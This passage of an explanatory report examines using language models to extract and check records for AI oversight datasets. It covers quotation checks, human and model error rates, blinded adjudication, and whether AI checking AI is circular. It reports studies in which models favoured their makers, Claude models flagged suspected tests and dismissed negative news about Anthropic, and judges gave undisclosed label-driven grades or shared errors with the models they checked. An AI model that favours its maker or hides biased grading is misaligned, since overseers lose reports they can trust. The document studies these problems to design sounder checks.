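| A negative becomes a positive | 6.5 K, from a sentence saying that films did not superconduct down to 6.5 K | "No outside group tested the final model" becomes "outside testing: yes" |

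The audit also found computed values that the database presented as measurements. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash identified 38 computed values in the sample, and the database had labelled only 23 of them as computed. The 93.4% figure doesn't count this mislabelling as an error, because the source paper does state the value for that material. Counting it would leave between 452 and 467 of the 500 records correct, or 90.4% to 93.4%.

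That stricter figure is the right one for an oversight dataset, because recording a planned safety test as completed is a serious error even if the quotation is genuine and about the right company.

Mistakes and predictions are also more common among the most striking values. The database labels 5.9% of all its records as predictions, but 41% of those at 250 K or above. Its highest temperature for an iron-based superconductor is 109 K. That value belongs to a single layer of iron selenide on another material, but the record assigns it to bulk iron selenide, whose real value is near 8 K. Lu uses this mistake to explain why the database needs the binding check, but the mistake passed the check because the source sentence does mention iron selenide.

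People who use incident data are likely to run into the same problem. If a journalist sorts a database by the number of people harmed, the records at the top will be the ones most likely to contain a misplaced figure. Checking the top 20 entries by hand would take very little time and protect the claims people are most likely to repeat.

### Applying the checks to an oversight record

Suppose a model records that Northlake used 4.1 GWh of energy to train its large model. The project first has to confirm that the record belongs in the dataset. For an index, it can use a fixed list of companies and products, so that a rival's model in a comparison table doesn't get its own entry. Incident databases have no such list, so the project has to check whether each report describes a separate event.

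For verbatim evidence, the model quotes the sentence on page 63, and a short program checks that the sentence is there and contains "4.1". The project should run this check on a saved copy, because companies edit their web pages.

Binding a claim to the company or model it describes is harder in AI oversight than in physics. A company's report may say "our model" for ten pages without repeating the name, so the program would have to get the name from the heading or the document's title. In an incident report, one sentence may name both the company that built a system and the company that used it, so finding the right name doesn't show which company did what.

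Plausibility rules can flag a training run that supposedly used less energy than one household, or an incident dated after the first article about it. But the program should send these values to a person instead of deleting them. Losing a few real measurements does little harm to a physicist with thousands of records, but it matters much more in an index of 13 companies, where a surprising value may be the most important finding.

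An oversight record needs labels such as "done", "planned" and "alleged" instead of "measured" and "predicted". If a sentence contains wording for both measured and predicted values, Lu's program treats the value as measured, and Lu recommends reversing that rule. The same caution makes sense for a sentence such as "We have finished internal testing and will invite outside testers next year", which shouldn't earn Northlake a point for outside testing.

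Finally, the project can compare the 4.1 GWh figure with Northlake's other documents and with news coverage. Ten articles that repeat one press release should count as one source. This comparison can make an outdated figure look better supported, because it has had more time to spread. None of the five checks covers dates, so an oversight project also needs to record the date and version of each source and look for a newer one before publishing.

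### Where source quotations fall short

A quotation that matches the source may not be the passage the model based its answer on. In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues ran the same prompts on the same papers from different user accounts. The values matched 90% of the time, but the supporting quotations matched 46% of the time. When they reran the prompts in June 2025, after Elicit had changed its default to a "high accuracy" mode, 77% of the values and 10% of the quotations matched those from the first run. Different passages can support the same value, so these mismatches aren't necessarily errors. But a reviewer should judge whether the quotation proves the value, and not treat it as a record of how the model got there.

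Absences are a worse problem, since there is usually no sentence to quote for "none found". A strict check can also create false absences. If it rejects a genuine disclosure, an index may give the company a zero. An index should therefore mark a rejected value as "unresolved" until someone has looked at it.

A quotation can't fully support a judgement either. A news story can establish that a chatbot gave someone dangerous medical advice, but it won't rate the harm as 4 out of 5. Even simpler labels can go beyond the evidence. When Xue and colleagues checked the output of ReviewPilot, running on gpt-6-luna, against the papers, they had to remove task and data-source labels that the papers didn't support, and separate experiments on people from assessments of AI agents. For fields like these, the record should include the labelling rule and the reasoning as well as the quotation, so that a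 reviewer can dispute the step from the quotation to the label or rating.

A program that checks a model's records against the source can reject correct paraphrases or accept false ones, depending on how strictly it matches text. If Northlake wrote "just over four million kilowatt-hours", an exact search for "4.1 GWh" would find nothing, as would a search of a Chinese document for a model's translation of it. Accepting approximate matches helps, but it also lets through small changes that reverse the meaning. "Northlake has completed an external audit" and "Northlake has not completed an external audit" score about 95 out of 100 on a standard measure of text similarity, far above the thresholds in the Gemini test. It is safer to require a quotation in the source's own words and language, match it exactly, and translate or convert units in a separate step that a person can check.

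A quotation check also can't reveal an error in the source itself. Comparing sources would expose a false energy figure only if someone other than Northlake had measured the energy, and much of what AI companies disclose is based on data that nobody outside the company has.

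## When a model and a person disagree, who is right?

Most tests of language models use people's answers as the reference standard. Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, pointed out that people make mistakes too, so a model's correct answer can be marked wrong.

Suppose a person fills in 1,000 yes-or-no fields and gets 50 wrong, while a model gets 30 different ones wrong. They disagree on 80 fields. If testers treat the person's answers as correct, they will measure the model's accuracy as 92%, though it is actually 97%, higher than the person's 95%. If the model and the person had made the same mistakes, their answers would have matched on those fields, and the model would have looked more accurate than it was.

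Many fields also have more than one defensible answer. Two accurate summaries of the same incident can emphasise different harms. If a model wrote one of them and a person wrote the other, a strict comparison would mark the model's summary as wrong.

### How often do people make mistakes?

Estimates of error rates in data extraction vary widely. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of 201 reviews that found errors in 1,762 of 10,386 extracted items, or 17%. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) found rates of up to 50%. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* cites rates as high as 77% for trial outcomes. The estimates differ partly because some studies count omissions and incomplete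 entries as errors, as well as wrong values.

Hamilton and colleagues also investigated why people's answers differ. Two experienced researchers extracted the data for ten published meta-analyses again, without seeing the original results. For the 40 study reports that both they and the original reviewers had used, there were 27 discrepancies:

- 9 were trivial differences between statistical programs.
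- 7 came from reading numbers off graphs.
- 7 arose because the original review hadn't fully explained which of a study's results to use.
- 3 were mistakes by the original reviewers.
- 1 had no known cause.

If a model had done the second extraction, a simple comparison with the published data would have blamed it for all 27.

### What caused 769 disagreements

Long and colleagues investigated disagreements between a model and people in the same way. They used a published review of AI in medical education, for which reviewers had answered 17 questions about each of 187 papers. GPT-4o answered the same questions, and its answers differed from the reviewers' in 769 of 3,179 cases (24.2%).

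Another model, GPT-5-mini, then compared each answer with the paper but not with the other answer. Two of the researchers sorted the errors into five types. Three count as inaccuracies: leaving out a major element, choosing a clearly wrong category, and claiming that the paper states something it doesn't. The other two count as insufficient answers: giving too little detail and choosing a category next to the best one.

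GPT-4o gave 48 inaccurate answers (1.51% of all answers) and the people gave 139 (4.37%). The other 583 disagreements (18.3%) involved no inaccuracy, and Long and colleagues call them differences of interpretation.

That label is generous for 253 of the 583 cases, in which at least one answer was insufficient. In the other 330, both answers were complete and justifiable. An oversight project would count many of the insufficient answers as errors, such as one that names only one of the two companies that deployed a system. Counting all the insufficient answers as errors raises the model's total to 183 (5.8%) and the people's to 285 (9.0%). The people still made more errors, but 1.6 times as many as the model instead of nearly 3 times.

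The totals also combine questions with very different results. In this table, "insufficient" includes answers that were one category off, and a single disagreement can involve errors on both sides.

| Question | Disagreements | Both answers justifiable | Model: inaccurate, insufficient | People: inaccurate, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of results | 83 | 73 | 0, 3 | 1, 7 |
| Medical specialty | 60 | 14 | 0, 13 | 28, 7 |
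| AI method | 47 | 3 | 5, 12 | 23, 9 |
| How far AI changed the task (four levels) | 97 | 1 | 16, 45 | 13, 34 |
| All 17 questions | 769 | 330 | 48, 135 | 139, 146 |

Nearly all disagreements over the summary of results were harmless, but almost none of those on the four-level scale were, and there the model made more errors than the people did. The four-level question is the one most like rating the severity of an AI incident, on which the two reviewers in the MIT pilot also agreed only weakly.

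Long and colleagues also propose a way to find troublesome questions before anyone fills in a dataset. They ran GPT-4o-mini five times on each question for each paper and had another model compare the answers. The more often the model contradicted itself on a question, the more it tended to disagree with people (a correlation of 0.85 across the 17 questions).

If a model's answers vary, the project first checks whether the source supports them, because some may be wrong. It then adds definitions or examples to the question and runs it again. If the answers converge, the wording was ambiguous. If they still vary, the question probably requires judgement, and people should decide how to handle it. This process takes very few resources, but it can't detect an error the model makes every time.

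### Reasons to doubt the comparison

Long and colleagues reworded the prompts until the model's agreement with the human answers stopped improving, and then measured the errors on the same papers. A new project wouldn't have finished human answers to tune its prompts on, so its model would probably make more mistakes. The tuned prompts also contained definitions that the original reviewers may not have used, so some of the 28 "wrong" specialties could reflect a different rule rather than carelessness.

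The error counts come only from disagreements, so they exclude any mistake that the model and a person both made. Tuning a model to match people makes these shared mistakes more likely.

Using GPT-5-mini as the judge is another weakness, because it comes from the same company as GPT-4o and models that judge models can share their errors. Long and colleagues don't report how often a person would have agreed with its verdicts. But even if GPT-5-mini missed none of GPT-4o's inaccuracies, about two-thirds of the 139 human inaccuracies would have to be false alarms for the difference to disappear. All the researchers are also named as inventors on a provisional patent application for the extraction method.

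The claim that people agree with each other no more often than the model agrees with them is weaker still. It covers only five questions and 30 papers, and the second set of human answers came from two of the study's researchers. With 30 papers, an agreement rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

The best-supported result is that outright errors by the model caused only a small share of the disagreements. It is also plausible that people made more errors than the model, but that finding depends much more on the tuned prompts and the judge.

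### Studies that favour people

Sollini, Pini and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Human researchers are superior to large language models*. In February and April 2025, they asked six chatbots to redo parts of their own published review of a prostate cancer treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at searching and found 13 of the 18 relevant papers. The chatbots that completed the extraction task filled in between 43% (ChatGPT with o3-mini-high) and 93% (DeepSeek R1) of 198 table entries correctly.

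The search result is a fair criticism of the chatbots, because the papers they missed do exist. The extraction result can't show that people are better, because the researchers used their own published table as the reference standard. The researchers therefore scored 100% by definition, and any mistake in the table counted against the chatbots.

The study's prompts were also kept plain to imitate users without special skills, so its results are a better guide to casual use than to a carefully built pipeline. Results varied even for the same model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 92% of entries right in February and 82% in April.

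Long and colleagues excluded Grok from the extraction test because it found the published review online and returned the researchers' table. They also excluded GPT-5, which had apparently been trained on the original review. A model that has found or been trained on a published transparency index could likewise reproduce its scores without reading any company documents, so high agreement with those scores is weak evidence that the model can produce new ones.

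Human ratings were also more reliable than the model's in *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, which tested a much older model. The task was to rate flaws in medical trials as low risk, some concerns or high risk. In 18 cases, Claude 2 and the published human rating were at opposite ends of the scale, and Claude 2 had chosen "low" in 16 of them. The researchers agreed with the human rating in six of the 18 cases and with Claude 2 in none. In the other 12, they preferred the middle rating, so by their judgement the human reference standard was wrong in those cases too.

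### Explicit facts and interpretation

These studies conflict partly because they tested different kinds of field. In *Critical Assessment of Large Language Models' (ChatGPT) Performance in Data Extraction*, Mahmoudi, Chang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on both kinds, using the same ten papers, which described computer models of the COVID-19 pandemic. Three fields recorded facts that the papers usually stated, such as the location. The other three required a judgement on a six-level scale, such as how fully the pandemic model included people's compliance with health rules. The researchers ran the tests in early 2024 and revised their prompts over seven rounds.

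| | Explicit fields | Interpretive fields |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 correct, final prompts | 28 of 30 (93%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Items on which the two human coders first disagreed | 6 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Highest possible average accuracy of the coders before discussion | 90% | 82% |

The last row follows from the disagreements, because when two coders give different answers, at most one can be right. Interpretive fields were harder for people too, but the model's accuracy fell much further.

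The researchers also rechecked their own answers wherever GPT-4's answers consistently differed from theirs across prompts. The model was right in four cases, all in explicit fields. In one, it had identified a paper as analysing COVID-19 testing, which both coders had missed. The researchers were right in six cases, all in interpretive fields, but they were judging their own work and may have been reluctant to overrule it.

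GPT-4's errors here were often false positives, whereas GPT-4o in Long and colleagues' study tended to leave things out. In six of its nine errors on compliance, GPT-4 reported that a paper discussed the subject when the coders had found no mention of it. A project should therefore measure whether its own model tends to report too much or too little.

Extracting a number sometimes requires interpretation. Oami and colleagues had two people judge whether the values extracted by the models were wrong. The judges agreed on 90% to 96% of verdicts for descriptive fields, depending on the model, but on only 76% to 87% for outcomes such as deaths. A trial may report deaths at several points in time and for several groups of patients, so someone has to decide which number the field calls for. The "number of people harmed" field in an incident database raises the same difficulty.

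### Hiding who gave which answer

Disagreements can be settled more fairly by a blinded adjudicator, who sees the source and the competing answers but not which came from a model. Without blinding, someone who distrusts AI may look harder for faults in the model's answers, and someone who built the tool may check them less carefully. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* found that only 41 of 142 studies (29%) explicitly reported blinding their human evaluators.

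The strongest result for a model in a study with blinded adjudication comes from *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. Adjudicators reviewed the published extractions blind, and their corrected answers became the reference standard for 495 studies. By that standard, otto-SR scored 93.1% and the human researchers scored 79.7%. This is better evidence than the comparison by Sollini and colleagues, because the human answers could be marked wrong. However, it comes from otto-SR's own developers, and the human result may not apply to specialists who know an index's rules well.

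Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) also used blinded adjudicators in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*. They compared extraction by people alone with extraction by Claude that a person then checked, so their study can't show how accurate Claude was alone. One limitation they list is that classifying errors "required subjective judgment". Blinding can remove favouritism, but two fair adjudicators may still interpret a vague rule differently.

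### How often do the indexes' own experts agree?

The independent scorers of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index agreed on 89.4% of values. Wan and colleagues report lower agreement in earlier years, at 85.3% in 2024 and 85.2% in 2023. Clearer rules may explain the improvement, since the team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators in 2025 and made several others more specific, but the companies and their disclosures had also changed.

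These figures give a realistic target for a model. A model that matched one scorer on 89% of indicators would be doing about as well as the other scorer. But if the team's file is missing a disclosure, both scorers will wrongly give a zero.

The AI Agent Index appears far more consistent, with discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350 fields (2.7%). But its second annotator reviewed existing answers, and a reviewer can easily accept a reasonable answer that differs from what they would have written themselves. Most fields also hold free text, which allows several acceptable wordings. The 2.7% therefore measures how often a reviewer objected, and is not comparable with the 10.6% disagreement between independent scorers. Staufer and colleagues could get a comparable figure by having a second annotator fill in a sample of fields without seeing the existing answers.

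Some of the AI Agent Index's rules leave room for honest disagreement. The paper defines "None found" to mean that the team found no public information, but the annotators' guide reserves it for when annotators are confident that the information doesn't exist. An annotator who searched briefly and found nothing could use the label under the first definition but not the second.

The guide also tells annotators not to count tests of an underlying model as tests of the agent "unless properly contextualized". The published entry for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, cites the safety document for Opus 4.5, one of the models it can run on, under both internal safety evaluations and outside testing. GPT-5.2's instructions for checking entries were to focus on the agent, not on underlying models. If it had answered "None found" for those two fields, a person could have defended either that answer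 or the published one.

### How to classify a disagreement

A project can use the following procedure to sort disagreements into model errors, human errors, ambiguous rules and changed sources. The order of the steps matters because an adjudicator can't fairly attribute an error to the model or the person before checking that both answers were based on the same document.

1. Save the original answers, the date of each, the rule and a copy of the source. People often change their minds after seeing another answer. In Hamilton and colleagues' study, the researchers reversed 10 of 13 disputed decisions about which studies to include after they saw the original reviewers' decisions, in some cases because they had first received incomplete criteria.
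2. Compare the versions of the source. If the company edited the page between the two readings, both answers may have been right at the time. The project should answer the question again from the version in force on its cut-off date.
3. Remove the names and put both answers in the same format. Length alone can give a model away, since Wan and colleagues' agent wrote much longer answers than the team did.
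4. Have an adjudicator read the source and the rule and write down an answer before seeing the other two. The adjudicator then decides whether the source supports one of them, both or neither. "Neither" has to be an option, because the model and the person can both be wrong.
5. If both answers are defensible, classify the rule as ambiguous. Rewrite it and recheck that field in every record, since the same ambiguity may have affected answers that nobody disputed.

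The table applies this to the invented company Northlake and the indicator for whether it disclosed the energy used in its final training run. In each case, the model answered "yes" and the person answered "no".

| What the adjudicator finds | Classification | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The model relied on the total for all Northlake's data centres | Model error | Change the field to "no" and add this case to the prompt as an example |
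| The person overlooked the figure on page 63 | Human error | Change the field to "yes" and recheck that person's other "no" answers from long reports |
| The only figure is for "training", and the rule doesn't explain whether a total that includes earlier test runs counts | Ambiguous rule | Decide whether it counts and apply the decision to every company |
| Northlake added the figure after the person had looked | Changed source | Use the version in force on the cut-off date |

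## Is it circular to have AI models check records about AI?

A check is circular to the extent that its result depends on what it is supposed to test. If a company audited its own accounts, outsiders would learn little from a clean report. People raise the same objection to using Claude or GPT to check records about the AI industry.

The circularity objection combines four worries. The company described in a record may have made the model that checks it. The model that fills in a field and the model that checks it may make the same errors. A model may have helped write the rules or answers that testers use to score models. And a model may read, or have learned from, text that earlier models wrote. Any of these can happen without the others, and each has a different remedy.

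### When the checker's maker is in the record

An AI company trains its model and has money and reputation at stake in what the model writes about the company. Training text written by the company's staff could make the model favour the company, even if the company didn't intend it.

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the search agent that ran on Claude also gathered evidence about Claude's maker, Anthropic. For Anthropic, it missed information on 9 indicators and added information on 13, close to the six-company averages of 8 and 13. These results give no sign that the agent searched harder for Anthropic's disclosures than for other companies'. But Anthropic is only one company, and the test compared information rather than judgements, so it can't rule out favouritism.

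Wan and colleagues were stricter about a human conflict of interest. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, started a job at Google in October 2025. According to the paper, the scores were final by then, Klyman took no further part, and a colleague independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. When a model checks records about its own maker, a project could similarly have a person or another company's model review that work.

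Finke and Casper (2026) tested directly for this kind of favour in *Corporate Loyalty*. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using a method they had registered in advance. Other models then graded each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was to the company in the story. After adjusting for some models being more favourable to every company and some stories being worse than others, the analysis gave each company a "partiality" score, the extra favour its models showed it. The maximum possible partiality is 1, and the last column converts the score to points on the grading scale.

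| Company | Partiality | Points on the 1-to-5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.04 |

The first four results are statistically significant and the last three are not. If Anthropic's 0.19 carried over to severity ratings in an incident database, roughly one rating in five would move by one step. The change would be hard to notice in a single record, but it could distort a comparison between companies.

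It may not carry over, though, because the prompts asked for things like context, opinions and advice, which leave much more room for spin than copying a date does. The models that did the grading showed no favour towards their own makers' models, though they didn't know which model had written each answer. For all four companies with a significant result, the newest model was the least partial. Finke and Casper suggest that models may be improving or getting better at recognising a test, or that this may be a coincidence.

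In at least 23 answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 suspected they were being tested when the story was more recent than their training data. In one, Sonnet 4.6 suggested that the user might be checking whether it would believe fabricated documents that made Anthropic look bad. Both models dismissed negative information about Anthropic more readily than about other companies. Almost every new entry in an incident database describes events more recent than the checker's training data, so a checker that behaves this way could wrongly reject true reports about its own maker.

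*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to questions that differed only in the company named. When a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the company was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results aren't a fair ranking of the companies.

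In another test, closer to checking a dataset, they asked coding agents to grade a file of answers that all came from one model but were labelled as coming from several. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. The agents mostly gave no sign that the labels had affected their grades. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex, so a project can't assume that such an instruction will work.

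A model may need to know who made it before it can favour its maker. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, had GPT-4o match names with good and bad words. On the public website, it favoured GPT over Claude 90% of the time. Through the programming interface, where it had no instruction stating which model it was, it did so 51% of the time, which is about chance. When the researchers told it that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini almost every time. These models are old, and matching words is very different from checking records, but the result shows a bias test should use the same instructions as the real pipeline.

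### Do models prefer their own writing?

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text, is a separate problem from loyalty to a company. It matters when a model checks fields it filled in itself. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that models favoured their own news summaries, and that the models best at recognising their own work favoured it most.

Later research has lowered the estimated size of this self-preference. A judge that picks its own wrong answer may do so because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges often chose that one too. The researchers attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to this uncertainty.

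Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a factor by having ten models each pick 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 and then rate the selections. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for quality and for how strict each judge was. But a selection labelled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than one labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

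Hiding the labels is therefore sensible, but it may not be enough when the judge reads prose. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them, and seeing the names made little difference. In November 2026, Popov's *Same Text, Different Filename* had three recent models rate the writing in 90 model-written texts. When the texts had no author's name attached, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points out of ten higher than expected, Gemini 4 Argon scored its own 0.55 higher, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 lower.

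These results are consistent with each other if the remaining preference is mostly for a familiar style of prose. That preference would have little effect on how a model checks a field that holds a date or a "yes", and more effect on how it checks a paragraph summarising an incident. None of these studies tested whether a model misreads facts about its maker, which is what an oversight project most needs to know.

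### When two models make the same mistake

A second checker is useful only if it catches some of what the first one misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another set, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

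In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models are using CAPA. CAPA works like kappa, but it subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy, and it uses the probability each model gives to every answer instead of only its first choice. Across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as capability rose. Judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was the more accurate of the two, scoring 51% against 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

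Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the trend. When the key is wrong, models that answer the question correctly are all marked wrong for the same answer, and such questions make up a growing share of the recorded errors as models improve. This is unlikely to explain all of the overlap, but it is a reason to treat the percentages as approximate.

Using a larger panel of models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 people served as the reference standard. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which gives the number of independent votes that the panel was worth:

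Effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Keeping only the best model from each company lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9. People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the apparent errors are debatable. But even on the sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel's effective number of votes was only 2.7.

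A majority vote can even be less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. An oversight project should therefore send a field to a person whenever the models' answers differ, even if only one model gives a different answer.

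### How much does a second company's model help?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

Both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The study covered 15 open-weight models and mostly used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The table applies those correlations to invented miss rates.

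| First checker misses | Second checker misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% |

Choosing a second checker from another model family helps a little, but the gain disappears if that checker is somewhat less accurate. In the measured results, pairing across families lowered the rate at which both checkers accepted a false claim from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. A project that wants to catch shared errors should choose its second checker mainly for accuracy.

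The best answer to this worry is also in the table, which shows that even with a correlation of 0.36, the second checker catches nearly six in ten of the errors the first one misses. A second checker is therefore worth having, as long as nobody treats agreement between the two as proof.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that needs no reference standard. Each model separately judges a claim and its opposite, for example "Northlake's policy covers contractors" and "Northlake's policy does not cover contractors". If two models accept both statements, they must have made the same error. In the paper's example, two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The test detects those 6 shared errors but misses the other 4, where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

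### Two judges and 500 superconductors

The audit of the superconductor database shows why agreement is hard to interpret. Two models from one company, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, checked the same 500 records against the source papers. A model from a different company had extracted the records.

| | V4-Pro accepts | V4-Pro rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1-Flash accepts | 453 | 14 | 467 |
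| V4.1-Flash rejects | 6 | 27 | 33 |
| Total | 459 | 41 | 500 |

Lu writes that the judges agreed on 470 records, but these counts give 453 + 27 = 480. The 470 is probably the number of records on which they agreed both on whether the value was in the text and on whether the text was about the right material. Lu reports that they differed on 30 records in that sense.

If the two sets of rejections were independent, they would share about three records (33 × 41 / 500 = 2.7). They share 27. Exact agreement is 96%, and chance agreement is 0.934 × 0.918 + 0.066 × 0.082 = 86.3%, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.863) / (1 − 0.863) = 0.71.

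The extra 24 or so don't measure correlated error, because two excellent judges would also reject many of the same records, the ones that are wrong. Two judges with the same blind spots could produce an identical table, as these invented cases show.

| | Records | Really wrong, if the judges are good | Really wrong, if they share blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 453 | 3 | 40 |
| Only one rejects | 20 | 10 | 10 |
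| Both reject | 27 | 27 | 14 |
| Total | 500 | 40 | 64 |

Kappa is 0.71 in both cases, even though the pair misses 3 of 40 faulty records in the first and 40 of 64 in the second, where it also rejects 13 good ones.

Only information from outside the two models can distinguish these cases. Lu read the 33 records that V4.1-Flash had rejected and found real mistakes in many of them, so at least some of the shared rejections are probably real faults. But if both models miss the same kinds of fault, those faults would be among the 453 records that both accepted, so a person would have to read a sample of those as well. Lu likewise concludes that the agreement is "not a guarantee about the records".

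### When a model helps to set the standard

A model that helps write the rules for a test may do well on it because the rules match the model's own way of reading. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker is a similar case, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with a prompt that it had helped to clarify.

This is a mild case, because people had already written the labels and the model couldn't change them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also plans to check the tracker against human-reviewed incidents that it will set aside. Two further tests would show whether the revised instructions are clearer or only suit Opus. The initiative could check whether other companies' models improve as much as Opus does, and it could have new reviewers label some incidents with the revised instructions. If the new reviewers agree with one another more often than reviewers did before, and their labels still match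 what the first reviewers meant, the clarifications are good even if a model proposed them.

Using a model's answers as the reference standard is a more serious problem. Kim and colleagues found that a judge used this way overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also understates the accuracy of models stronger than itself.

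Errors that a checker shares with the reference answers can make a less accurate checker rank above a more accurate one. Suppose a model supplies the reference answers for 1,000 yes-or-no fields and gets 100 wrong. Checker A, from the same company, gets 150 wrong, including 60 that the reference also gets wrong. Checker B gets 100 wrong, including 10 that the reference also gets wrong. Checker A then matches the reference on 870 fields and Checker B on 820, so A ranks higher even though B makes fewer errors.

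| | True accuracy | Disagreements with the reference | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 85% | 40 + 90 = 130 | 87% |
| Checker B | 90% | 90 + 90 = 180 | 82% |

A project that trusted this test would choose the worse checker. Kohli avoided one benchmark because some of its answers came from agreement between GPT-4o and Claude.

Research on maker bias has the same problem. Finke and Casper used Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick out most of the damaging stories, and Google's models were among those they tested. However, they also added 17 stories suggested by human experts and checked the grading models for bias. Betley and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to decide whether models, including Claude, had disclosed their bias. Neither choice invalidates the results, but human grades for a sample of the answers would make both studies more convincing.

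### When models read what models wrote

Models may already have written much of the material a checker reads. Finke and Casper cite 2025 estimates that 9% of online news articles are at least partly AI-generated and that at least 30% of new web pages in Google's results contain substantial AI text.

Circular checking could make a mistake look like a confirmed fact. Suppose a model enters the wrong date for an incident in a database. A news site's model uses the entry to write an article, and a checker later finds the article and counts it as a second source for the date. If the article ends up in training data, later models may also give the wrong date before they read any sources.

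What a model learned in training can override the evidence it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) had 13 models grade answers against a supplied reference answer, then replaced the reference with a different one. Models that followed the new reference would have stayed just as accurate, but accuracy fell by anywhere from less than one percentage point to more than 50. In an oversight dataset, a checker might reject a record of a company's new policy because it learned the old one in training. People and companies can also word a source to sway a model that reads it.

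Where a text's facts came from matters more than who wrote it. If Northlake's model drafted its incident policy and the company published it, the document is still Northlake's policy and a proper source for the field. An AI-written news story is also harmless if the checker traces it back to the court filing. The danger is accepting a retelling as evidence, which was a problem long before language models.

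### What makes a check independent?

Publishing the evidence behind each record does the most to reduce the circularity. If a record includes the source, the exact passage and the rule used to get the value from that passage, anyone can repeat the check, and it no longer matters much which company's model did it first. This works less well for severity ratings and "none found" entries.

Using models from different makers protects well against bias towards a company, but only weakly against errors the models share. A reasonable rule is that no model should be the only checker of a record about its own maker. The second model should start from the source, without seeing the first model's answer or explanation.

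Of these safeguards, only human-labelled samples can reveal an error that all the models share. The samples have to include records on which the models agreed, and the labellers shouldn't see the models' answers first. Where possible, they should also work from original documents rather than the converted text or news summaries that the models read.

Finally, a project can test for maker bias by swapping company names. Suppose it takes 50 incident reports and makes two versions of each, one that names Northlake as the deployer and one that names a rival. Northlake's own model and a model from an unrelated company then rate the severity of both versions. These are invented averages:

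| Checker | Northlake named | Rival named | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
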